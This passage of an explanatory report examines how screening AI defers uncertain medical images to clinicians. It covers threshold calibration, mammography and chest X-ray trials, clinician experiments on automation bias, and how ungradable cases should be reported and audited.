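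To control the miss rate, the clinic takes calibration patients who have the disease and tries thresholds from the most cautious to the least. At each threshold, it counts the patients the software would wrongly clear, adds one as a safety margin, and divides by the total number of these patients plus one. It keeps the least cautious threshold whose result is within the limit. With 199 patients and a limit of 5%, the software may wrongly clear at most nine, because (9 + 1)/200 is exactly 5%.

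For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this gives the same threshold as the class-conditional method. The two differ when the losses vary. For example, a programme could count a missed case of proliferative retinopathy as 1 and a missed moderate case as 0.3, then limit the average loss.

This guarantee also holds only on average. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) contrasts it with stricter methods that, with high probability, keep the loss below the limit for the particular threshold the clinic uses. These methods suit a clinic that will calibrate once and then screen for years, but they need more data. When Li and colleagues tried one on their 31 patients, it deferred all of them.

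These guarantees hold in a new clinic only if its cases resemble the calibration cases, and a new camera or a different policy on drops can make them differ. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) gives two remedies, reweighting the old calibration cases or collecting new ones. Reweighting counts an old case more heavily if it resembles the new clinic's cases. If only a few old cases do, the result depends almost entirely on them, so the clinic needs a larger calibration set (*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, 2026). Collecting new cases at the clinic is safer, because reweighting by image appearance also fails if similar-looking images carry a different risk of disease there, as happens when prevalence changes.

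### Confidence scores that no threshold can fix

Doku proves that raising a confidence threshold can lower the AI's accuracy on the cases it still grades unless, for every band of confidence, the AI is on average at least as accurate on the cases above the band as on those in it. A clinic can check this by sorting its calibration cases into bands. If the most confident band has a higher error rate than the one below, the clinic needs a different confidence score.

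A deferral threshold is especially likely to fail for rare conditions. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from their records and chest X-rays. Setting aside the least certain cases lowered the best model's average score for telling who had a condition from 0.739 to 0.705, when it should have raised it. On this score, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Abstention worked worst for conditions with a large calibration error among the patients who had them. That error averaged 49 percentage points, while the overall calibration error was only 2.

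A perfectly calibrated model could produce much the same numbers that the researchers attribute to miscalibration. Suppose 7% of patients have a condition and the model cannot tell which ones, so it gives everyone a 7% probability. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its probability is 93 percentage points too low for each patient who has the condition. One condition in the study fits this pattern closely, with errors of 0.6 points overall and 92 points among the patients who had it.

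The abstention rule in the study sent a human the cases whose predicted chance of disease was closest to 50%. It did not send the ill patients to whom the model gave a 7% chance, so their disease would be missed. A rule that treats a missed case as much worse than a deferral would also defer the patients at 7%. If the model gives nearly everyone 7%, this rule would defer nearly everyone, which is right when the model cannot distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

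Vision-language models answer written questions about images, so asking the model how sure it is seems to be an easy way for a clinician to get a confidence score. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, asked eight such models whether single slices of brain MRI scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. The slices came from 150 people treated for brain tumours and 100 healthy volunteers.

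For the tumour patients, the researchers used the correct answers to test every possible threshold. No threshold gave any of the eight models a set of answers with an error rate of 5% or less. If a 10% error rate was allowed, Gemma-4-12B could answer 24.4% of the slices and the other models at most 2.5%. MedGemma-4B, a model tuned for medicine, had an average confidence of 95% but missed more than half of the slices with lesions. When Gemma-4-12B answered "tumour", its average confidence was 97% whether it was right or wrong.

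Testing only on healthy volunteers could have hidden these problems. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% target on the volunteers without deferring any slices, but it missed 58% of the patients' lesion slices. The reliability of a "tumour" answer also depended heavily on how many slices showed a lesion. Lesions appeared in 70% of the patients' slices, and 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "tumour" answers on those slices were wrong. If lesions had appeared in only 10% of slices, 81% of its "tumour" answers would have been wrong.

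The correct answers came from outlines that experts had drawn using several types of scan, but the models saw only one slice of one type, so some lesions may not have been visible to them. Even when the researchers kept only large lesions and clearly normal slices, the four models they rechecked could not meet the 5% target. All eight models were open-weight and fairly small (3 to 27 billion parameters), so the study does not show how the largest commercial models would perform.

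A model's stated confidence may be unreliable because it is asked to put that confidence in words. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) trained a medical vision-language model to give a probability for each possible answer instead of writing one out. Compared with a version of the same model trained to write its answers, it was about as accurate in three of four kinds of task, and the measured gap between its probabilities and the actual results was 9 to 126 times smaller. The written version was better at counting cells. Each kind of task had at most 200 test cases, and the new version also learned from more detailed labels, which may explain part of the improvement. A clinic would still have to calibrate these probabilities on its own patients.

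### One threshold or several?

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) provides the best argument for separate thresholds. Blum, Morant and colleagues ran a commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three types of machine. The AI scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the best single threshold was 23. At that threshold, the AI flagged 23.5% of mammograms from the Siemens machines but only 5.0% of those from the Philips machines, where it caught just 65.7% of cancers.

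| | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold (Siemens / GE / Philips) | 23 / 23 / 23 | 37 / 30 / 16 |
| Mammograms flagged, all machines | 18.6% | 12.7% |
| Cancers caught, all machines | 83.8% | 85.4% |
| Cancers caught, Philips | 65.7% | 77.1% |
| Cancers caught, Siemens | 90.5% | 87.8% |

Separate thresholds cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. They did not solve the Philips problem, since radiologists had caught 94.3% of the cancers on those machines. Blum and colleagues suggest that a programme might have to stop using the AI on some devices. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same women, and the Philips group included only 35 cancers.

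The small numbers are also the main argument for using one threshold for all clinics. A programme with 300 diseased patients can test one threshold well, but if it divides them among ten clinics, each has only 30, and much of the difference between the ten thresholds will be due to chance. A single threshold is also easier to explain and check. The London services had separate thresholds from the start and still got too many recalls, because the thresholds were based on data that were years out of date.

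The programme can avoid much of the conflict by calibrating separately but using the same cut-off everywhere. Each type of camera gets its own conversion from the software's score to a probability of disease, and every clinic defers patients above the same probability, such as 2.5%. A new clinic can start with the conversion for its type of camera, correct it for local prevalence, and rely more on its own data as they accumulate. Different cut-offs make sense if deferral is a greater burden in some clinics than in others.

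Separate thresholds for groups of patients are harder to justify. They could help when a shared threshold misses more disease in one group than in another, which can happen even if the probabilities are accurate, for instance if cataracts make early lesions harder to see in older people. Equalising the miss rates would then require a more cautious threshold for older patients, and more of them would have to travel to a specialist. A programme could reasonably accept that for age, because it records age reliably and has plenty of cases. Ethnicity is more difficult because records are often incomplete and the groups can be tiny. Kelly and colleagues had only 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity, too few to show whether the AI did worse for them, let alone to set a threshold. For such a group, it is better to keep the shared threshold, report the miss rate with its margin of error, and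 collect more cases.

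## Does handing uncertain cases to clinicians work in mammography, chest X-rays and other imaging?

A threshold determines which cases the software defers, but the diagnosis then depends on the clinician. The best evidence on sharing work between AI and clinicians comes from mammography, where a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women had good results. That trial did not test how clinicians behave when software tells them it has declined to answer. An experiment with 259 American clinicians did, and they left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they had without AI.

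### Decision referral in mammography

Many breast screening programmes, including Germany's, have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. If software could safely clear the obviously normal ones, radiologists would have more time for the rest.

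Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed decision referral, in which software gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 1. If the score is below a lower threshold, the software fills in a report calling the mammogram normal. All other mammograms go to a radiologist, who reads them without seeing the score. If the radiologist calls a mammogram normal but its score is above an upper threshold, the software shows a warning, called a safety net.

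The team simulated decision referral on stored mammograms from the German programme. The most demanding test compared it with a single radiologist's original decision on each of 82,851 mammograms from two screening sites that had supplied no training data.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal mammograms cleared without a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
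| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, clearing more and warning less | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, clearing less and warning more | 91.8% | 92.6% | 44.5% |

The AI alone was worse than a radiologist, but the combination was better than either. This worked because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists on the mammograms it was confident about, and the radiologists read the rest. In the main setting, the combination would find 26 more of every 1,000 cancers than one radiologist and raise about ten fewer false alarms per 1,000 healthy women.

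It is less clear that decision referral would improve on two radiologists. The test included only cancers that the screening programme had found, not those that both readers had missed, so double reading had a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The simulation also assumed radiologists would accept every prefilled report and every warning. If they overruled correct warnings, some of the extra cancers would go undetected. Vara, the company behind the software, funded the study.

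### Learning where radiologists do better

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system from Google and DeepMind. CoDoC is a simple form of learning to defer that can be added to a finished diagnostic product without retraining it. For each past case, it needs only the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis.

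CoDoC uses past cases to estimate, for each possible score, whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right. Suppose that among past mammograms with scores around 0.4, radiologists were right 90% of the time and the AI 70%. CoDoC would then send new mammograms with that score to a radiologist. When there are few past cases, these estimates vary erratically from one score to the next, so CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores.

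The main test used stored mammograms from 25,856 women at two English centres. It counted every cancer that doctors confirmed within 39 months, including those that screening had missed, so all the sensitivities are lower than in the German study.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
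| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

The third arrangement is impressive because it matches double reading in cancer detection with a third of the work. According to the paper's abstract, this arrangement cut false positives by 25%, but the specificities in the table imply about 21%. The paper also describes deferral to one reader as more accurate than double reading, which is generous because deferral to one reader found 64.4% of cancers and double reading found 67.6%.

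CoDoC can learn from very few cancers. With 26 to learn from in an American dataset, it raised specificity from the radiologists' 84.5% to 90.9% and kept sensitivity at their 96.7%. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so missing one more would have lowered sensitivity by about three percentage points.

### Trials in which AI decides how many radiologists look

Simulations like these have led to trials with real patients. The largest completed one is MASAI, which randomised 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

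*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and are a good measure of what screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

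The trial does not establish a 12% cut in interval cancers, although AusDoc's headline reports one. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of less than 20%, so the result narrowly met their standard.

The reduction in workload is much more certain. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (61,248 versus 109,692), according to ScienceBlog. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI also detected 29% more cancers.

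MASAI had a cautious design, in which a radiologist still read every mammogram. The AI sorted women by their risk of cancer, not by the uncertainty of its assessment. A mammogram with an obvious tumour gets a score of 10 and two readers, even though the AI's assessment may be highly certain. The radiologists also had the AI's help in finding cancers, so the trial cannot show how much of the higher sensitivity came from the sorting.

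In Spain, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested a strategy in which AI alone cleared low-risk mammograms and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the trial included 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. The strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. A summary from the French Institut national du cancer describes the trial as paired, meaning that every mammogram went through both the AI strategy and standard double reading. Two radiologists could therefore still catch a cancer that the AI had cleared, a protection that women would lose if a programme adopted the strategy.

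AI can also send cases back to humans after they have decided. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a study at a British centre where two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, with a third if they disagreed. If they decided not to recall the woman but the AI flagged the mammogram, two or three senior readers looked at it again with the suspicious regions marked. The extra review adds work, but it can only change a decision from "no recall" to "recall", so the AI cannot cause a missed cancer.

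*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, lists several other arrangements. In one, women in the top 1% of AI risk scores are recalled unless the radiologist sees an obvious false positive. A result for one arrangement is weak evidence about another, even if both use the same software.

England has begun a larger trial called EDITH, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in December that recruitment had started. Live trials are worth the expense partly because simulations miss practical problems. In a simulation using stored mammograms, Kelly and colleagues calculated that replacing the second reader with AI would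 cut reading time by 32% and find 17.7% more cancers. But when they ran the same AI on newly taken mammograms, without affecting anyone's care, its thresholds needed recalibrating.

### Chest X-rays and OCT scans

Some chest X-ray software writes the report itself when a film looks normal and passes everything else to a radiologist. This is like the Spanish strategy for mammograms, but it is harder to do safely because the software has to rule out many conditions instead of one disease, including pneumonia, a tumour, a collapsed lung, a broken rib and an enlarged heart. No radiologist sees the films the software signs off, so a missed finding may come to light only when the patient gets worse.

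Studies of tuberculosis screening give some idea of how accurate such software can be, although they test it on a different task. *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* tested two models in a population where HIV was common, one for tuberculosis and one for abnormalities in general. At a high-sensitivity threshold, the tuberculosis model caught more cases than radiologists but raised more false alarms. At a more balanced threshold, it was about as good as ten highly experienced radiologists on both measures. The general model met the targets set in advance. The results did not affect anyone's care, so the study cannot show what happens to patients whose films go unread.

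In routine tuberculosis screening, the software usually reads the X-ray and picks out people who need a confirmatory laboratory test. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* describes this as the most widely implemented use of AI for the disease. Handing a case to a laboratory is simpler than handing it to a doctor because the AI's report doesn't affect the test result.

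Dvijotham and colleagues tested whether adding radiologists would improve that selection. They used five commercial AI products and X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the products without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, and sent roughly a quarter to a third of the X-rays to a radiologist. It did not improve the other two products.

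The team then checked whether any rule based on those two products' scores could have helped. They let CoDoC train on the test cases and choose up to ten separate score ranges to defer, which is not a fair test but shows the best possible result. Deferral still gained almost nothing, because both products were already better than the radiologists and their scores did not pick out a group of films on which the radiologists had a useful advantage. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before paying anyone to read deferred cases.

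Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to build a three-dimensional picture of the layers of the retina. It shows swelling at the macula directly, whereas a flat photograph gives only indirect signs. *Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for diabetic macular edema detection* (Cheng, 2026), a summary of work by Nguyen and colleagues, reports that a model for detecting this swelling in people with diabetes achieved accuracy, sensitivity and specificity above 90% in a screening programme and flagged uncertain scans for specialists. This is promising, but a model can easily reach 90% if it flags every difficult scan. To judge whether the division of work succeeds, a clinic also needs to know how many scans the model flags and how often the specialists are right about them.

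### The assumption behind the simulations

Simulations of deferral take the clinician's answer from old records. If CoDoC defers an English mammogram from 2014, the simulation uses the radiologist's original decision. This assumes that clinicians decide deferred cases exactly as they would without AI.

The radiologist in 2014 read the mammogram as part of an ordinary batch, without knowing that software would later be unable to grade it reliably. A radiologist who receives it as a deferred case knows that the software did not grade it. Knowing this might lead to a more careful reading, but it might also make the radiologist less confident, or suggest that nothing is obviously wrong, on the assumption that the AI would have flagged a clear tumour. The batch is also different because the easy cases have been removed.

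The Swedish and Spanish trials do not depend on this assumption, because radiologists actually worked with the AI. But in both trials the AI gave radiologists extra information about the mammograms they read, rather than withholding an answer and leaving them to decide alone.

### What 259 clinicians did when the AI deferred

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption with clinicians who treat patients in American hospitals. They used the records of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot keep up with the body's needs. The three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient can have any combination of them, or none. The standard treatment is antibiotics for pneumonia,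 diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to establish the correct diagnoses. An AI model had also scored each patient from 0 to 100 for each condition, based on the chest X-ray, laboratory results, vital signs and demographics. Of its 135 predictions, the model did well on 107, with an average accuracy of 91%, and very badly on the other 28, which were for 23 patients and had an average accuracy of 10%.

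Each clinician assessed nine patients in an online survey. For every patient, they read a written summary, looked at the X-ray, rated how likely each of the three conditions was, and chose treatments. The first three patients came without AI. The researchers then randomised the clinicians into two groups for the remaining six patients, three of whom had at least one bad prediction:

- 125 clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, including the bad ones.
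- 134 clinicians saw the good predictions, but in place of each bad one they saw the message "the model defers to you".

Clinicians in the second group had to confirm that they understood the message before they could continue. They did this by ticking a statement that the AI might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

The main results cover only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was bad.

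| | No AI | Bad prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

(The rows come from separate statistical models, so they do not add up exactly.)

Showing clinicians bad predictions did a lot of harm. Hiding those predictions and deferring to the clinicians removed almost all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. A simulation based on the clinicians' decisions without AI would have predicted 31 missed treatments for every 100 that patients needed. With deferral there were 42, over a third more.

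The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Missed treatments matter more than overall accuracy for this illness, because leaving a severe infection untreated is often worse than giving unnecessary antibiotics. The reported tests compare each AI group with the no-AI cases, not with each other, so it is less certain that deferral was better than showing the bad predictions.

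### Why did they miss more?

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons. Clinicians may have taken "defers" to mean that the AI had found nothing, even though they had ticked a statement saying it did not mean this. Or they may have shown availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely if it comes to mind easily. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia, heart failure is the obvious explanation for the patient's breathlessness, and the clinician may stop looking for a second one.

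Both explanations are plausible, and the study cannot distinguish between them. It does show that two simple remedies are not enough. The compulsory statement should have prevented the misunderstanding, and the response form asked about each condition separately, so nobody could overlook pneumonia entirely.

The order of the cases may also have mattered. Clinicians always saw the patients without AI first, so they may have been more tired or hurried by the time they saw a deferral. To explain the results, tiredness would have to increase missed treatments without increasing unneeded ones, which is possible if tired people tend to do less.

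Clinicians who had used decision-support tools at work seemed to handle deferral better. It raised the rate of missed treatments by only 2 percentage points among the 78 who had used such tools, compared with 13 points among the 181 who had not. Overall accuracy also recovered fully in the experienced group. This suggests that people can learn what a deferral means. However, the analysis was exploratory and had no significance tests, and the experienced clinicians were also older, more often male and more often physicians. Being a physician probably doesn't explain the difference, because deferral raised the rate of missed treatments by 11 points among physicians as a whole and by 10 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

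The study has other limits that matter for screening clinics. The clinicians read written cases for a $50 gift card, and might be more careful with a patient in front of them. They also had to consider several conditions for each patient, and saw predictions for only some of them. Much retinal software gives a single answer or none, so there is no other prediction to distract the clinician. But the problem could still arise, for example if the software reported on one eye and deferred on the other, or graded retinopathy but could not assess the macula.

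The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Software in a real clinic would not have those diagnoses, so it would show some wrong predictions and hide many correct ones. The partial recovery in accuracy is therefore probably close to the best that deferral could achieve in this setting. The main results leave out the 107 predictions on which the AI was usually right, so they do not show that clinicians did worse with AI overall.

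### An earlier experiment with wildlife photographs

Deferral helped people in an earlier experiment, which makes the clinical result more surprising. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. This is often difficult because the animal may be far away or camouflaged. Each participant saw 80 photographs that an AI had deferred: 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both.

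People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time with only the note. Bondi and colleagues think the note led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, though they did not measure how long people spent on each photograph.

Showing the AI's prediction made people less accurate on average. Seeing the prediction alone raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it was right, but lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points when it was wrong. This is probably because people and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same photographs. Most people already agreed with the AI when it was right, so seeing its prediction helped little, but they were already unsure when it was wrong, which made them easier to mislead.

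Software need not always hide its prediction. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about exactly half of them. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would help on average whenever the AI was right about more than 63% of deferred cases. The hidden predictions in the clinical study were right only about 10% of the time, so showing them was almost certain to do harm.

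The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why deferral helped in one and increased missed cases in the other. The wildlife task had one question per photograph, so there were no other predictions to distract participants. Its participants were laypeople, and their mistakes would harm nobody. The baselines also differed, because people who saw no message in the wildlife experiment already knew that an AI was involved, while the clinicians assessed their first three patients before hearing about the AI. The wildlife paper's main results are for overall accuracy, which can improve even if people miss more animals, as long as false alarms fall by more.

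Bondi and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other tasks or to experts. Two specialists who took the same survey also did better when they knew that the AI had deferred, but two people are too few to establish whether the results hold for experts.

### What should a deferral message say?

The message "The model defers to you" gives the clinician very little information. A more useful message for a retinal photograph might read: "No AI result for the left eye. The photograph is too dark to assess, and disease may be present. Widen the pupil and take another." If the photograph is sharp but the model is unsure, the message should state this and request a human grader.

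Telling people that the AI had deferred improved accuracy in the wildlife experiment. The clinical study did not compare the deferral message with omitting the prediction without explanation, so it is unknown whether the wording caused the missed treatments or whether any missing score would have had the same effect.

Telling clinicians that disease may still be present directly addresses the first of the two suggested reasons. The clinicians had already agreed to a similar statement once, at the start, and it did not prevent the problem. A reminder beside every deferred result might work better, but neither experiment tried it. It could also lead clinicians to treat or refer healthy people.

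The message should name what the software has not assessed, whether that is an eye, the macula or one of several diseases. This might reduce availability bias, especially if the deferred item is as prominent on the screen as the results. Since asking about every condition was not enough in the clinical study, the software could hide all its predictions until the clinician has recorded a first opinion. That would take longer and is also untested in these experiments.

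Neither experiment gave a reason for the deferral. A reason should help staff choose between a retake and a human reader, but it could also make them worry less about the patient. If the screen shows that the photograph was too dark, a nurse may conclude that the camera is the problem. Neither study measured whether telling staff what to do next gets more patients examined, though it seems obviously useful, especially in a clinic where nobody can read a retinal photograph.

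Jabbour and colleagues suggest that formal training might reduce the missed treatments, and the results for experienced clinicians give some support to this. Staff could practise on deferred cases with known diagnoses and see how many of those patients had the disease, which would probably teach them more than a single tick-box.

Whether to show the AI's best guess on a deferred case should depend on how reliable such guesses are, which a clinic can estimate from past patients. If they are little better than chance, as in the wildlife experiment, hiding them is safer. But in the chest X-ray study by Sun and colleagues, the router did best when it could send some cases to radiologists who saw the AI's suggestions. The message should report a visible lesion even if the guess is hidden and the rest of the photograph is blurred.

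## How should deferral be reported, audited and regulated?

Published accuracy figures for screening AI often leave out the patients whose images the software could not grade. The rules for these products barely cover those patients either, so a clinic mostly has to find out for itself what happens to them.

### One set of patients, several accuracy figures

Suppose 100 people with referable disease come for screening. The software cannot grade the images of 20 of them, and it detects the disease in 72 of the other 80. Its sensitivity is 90% (72 of 80) if researchers leave out those 20, 72% (72 of 100) if they count them as missed, and 92% (92 of 100) if they count them as referred.

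Specificity changes too. Suppose 900 people without the disease also come, and the software cannot grade 100 of them and clears 720 of the other 800.

| What researchers do with patients who have no result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90% | 90% |
| Count them as sent home | 72% | 91% |
| Count them as referred | 92% | 80% |

Performance figures that exclude the cases the software declines to grade are suitable for judging how well it reads the images it accepts, but not for planning a screening programme, because a product could improve them by refusing to grade every difficult eye.

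Counting these patients as sent home is right for a clinic that does nothing more for them. Such a clinic misses 28 of its 100 cases, although its specificity looks slightly better because it doesn't refer the 100 healthy people whose images failed. Counting them as referred is right for a clinic that sends them all to a specialist, as long as they go. Many clinics fall between the two. If a human grader reviews the failed images from the 20 patients with disease and identifies it in 12, the clinic's sensitivity is 84%.

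Sensitivity and specificity must follow the same rule for ungradable images. A brochure that combined the 92% sensitivity with the 90% specificity would report results no clinic could achieve, because it would count ungradable patients as referred if they were ill but ignore them if they were healthy.

The rule for counting ungradable patients can greatly change the reported accuracy. The UK National Screening Committee's evidence review, *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), tabulates the counts from the German hospital where Poschkamp and colleagues tested IDx-DR. Of 267 patients with more-than-mild retinopathy and at least some photographs, the software found 165, missed 18 and gave no result for 84. Its sensitivity was 90% with the ungradable patients left out, 62% if they counted as missed and 93% if they counted as referred. Its specificity was 83% with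 the ungradable patients left out and 59% if the hospital referred them all.

### What published studies do

Many studies leave out patients whose images cannot be graded. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (Luo and Wang, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of AI that looks for age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss, in retinal photographs. Most excluded ungradable images from the final analysis. One counted them as referable, and one treated them as a separate category.

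The seven studies of diabetic retinopathy that the UK National Screening Committee examined most closely handled ungradable images differently. Three excluded the images or patients that the software could not grade. Two counted ungradable images as positive. A Czech study also counted them as positive, but first removed the 9.3% of patients whose images were ungradable in both eyes. The seventh, a large English comparison, counted the software's failures as positive, but its main sensitivity figures excluded patients whose images human graders had called ungradable.

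Stanford's was one of the studies that left patients out. Of the 180 patients who later had an eye examination, 100 had no AI result, so the study's 95.5% sensitivity for IDx-DR is based on the other 80.

A meta-analysis of EyeArt pooled 17 studies with 162,695 examinations and found a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81%. According to Eyes On Eyecare's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system*, the studies had no standard definition of an ungradable image and often did not explain how the software processed them. The researchers thought this probably contributed to the wide variation in specificity. A pooled figure is hard to interpret if some studies count a blurred photograph as a false alarm and others ignore it.

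Researchers could solve most of this by publishing how many people got a positive result, a negative result or no result, separately for those with and without the disease. In the example above, these six numbers are 72, 8 and 20 for people with the disease, and 80, 720 and 100 for people without it. Readers can then calculate whichever figure fits their own clinic.

### An audit that a clinic could run

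A clinic that keeps its rejected photographs and a list of everyone who leaves without a result can find out how many of its own deferred patients get a diagnosis, which it cannot learn from a trial.

| Measure | Failure that it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of patients who leave without an AI result | The software answers too few people to be useful |
| The same share by site and by camera | A bright room, a dirty lens or an unsuitable camera |
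| The same share by operator | Someone needs more training |
| The same share by age, ethnicity and other patient groups | Some groups bear most of the extra travel and delay |
| Retakes and use of drops per patient | Staff are working too hard for a respectable final rate, or have stopped retaking |
| Experts' reading of a random sample of accepted images | The gate lets unreadable images through, or the software misses disease |
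| Experts' reading of a random sample of rejected images | The gate is too strict |
| Time from the first photograph to a final diagnosis | A backlog at the grader or the specialist |
| Share of deferred patients who get a diagnosis | Patients drop out after the clinic defers them |
| Disease among deferred patients | The clinic is treating a dangerous group as a low priority |

The first measure should count everyone who sits down at the camera, so that operators cannot improve their figures by leaving out eyes that are hard to photograph.

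Operators should be compared over several months. Someone who photographs 40 patients a month and has a long-run failure rate of 10% will have between one and eight failures in most months by chance alone, so a manager who reacts to each month's figure will mostly be reacting to chance. The comparison should also adjust for the patients' ages.

The clinic should give experts a mix of accepted and rejected images without showing them the software's decisions. At least two experts should read each image, because experts often disagree about which images are readable.

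A small sample is enough to reveal that software is accepting far too many unreadable images. In Punjab, human graders could not read about 7% of the eyes that the software had graded. At that rate, a random sample of 100 accepted eyes from a clinic would almost certainly include several unreadable ones.

Missed disease is much harder to find this way. Suppose 5% of patients have referable disease and the software catches 87% of it. Fewer than 1% of the people it clears then have the disease, so a sample of 300 of them would contain about two missed cases. If the software's sensitivity fell to 70%, the same sample would contain about five. A clinic could easily see four in either situation, so to tell them apart it needs to take a larger sample or pool its results with other clinics.

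Waiting times that cover only completed visits can make follow-up look better than it is. If 30 of 100 deferred patients see a specialist after a typical wait of 20 days and the other 70 never go, the reported wait will still be 20 days. The clinic should instead report how many of the 100 had a diagnosis after one month, three months and six months.

The disease rate among deferred patients is also based only on those who attend, as it was in Pittsburgh. To estimate the rate among those who don't, the clinic can choose a few dozen of them at random and make a special effort to examine them, for example by paying for transport.

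### Why the abstention rate cannot show safety

The share of patients without a result is the easiest of these measures to collect, but it is not enough on its own. Suppose two products each screen 1,000 people, 50 of whom have referable disease, and each abstains on 100.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 10% | 10% |
| Diseased patients without a result | 15 | 5 |
| Diseased patients wrongly cleared | 2 | 8 |
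| Cases lost if every deferred patient is examined | 2 | 8 |
| Cases lost if no deferred patient is examined | 17 | 13 |

Products A and B have the same abstention rate in both clinics, but product A is better at recognising the cases it might get wrong. This makes it much safer than product B in a clinic with good follow-up, but it loses more cases than product B where there is no follow-up.

A fall in the deferral rate from 15% to 5% could come from a better camera, a software update that accepts poorer images, or staff who no longer submit images of eyes that are hard to photograph. The expert readings and the count of patients with no photograph can distinguish between these explanations.

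Accuracy should be reported with the abstention rate, because two equally accurate systems can need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that audit patients' written records, for example to check whether someone developed kidney injury after a scan. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own (72.8% and 72.5%). To reach 76% with human help, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. The researchers chose each review rule on one set of cases and tested it, unchanged, on another. A buyer of screening software could similarly ask how much human review is needed to reach a stated miss rate, measured on new patients.

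### The English comparison of eight systems

The best independent test of commercial retinal AI is *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invited the makers of 25 products to take part, and eight agreed. The team ran all eight products on 1.2 million photographs from about 200,000 consecutive visits to the North East London screening programme in 2021 and 2022.

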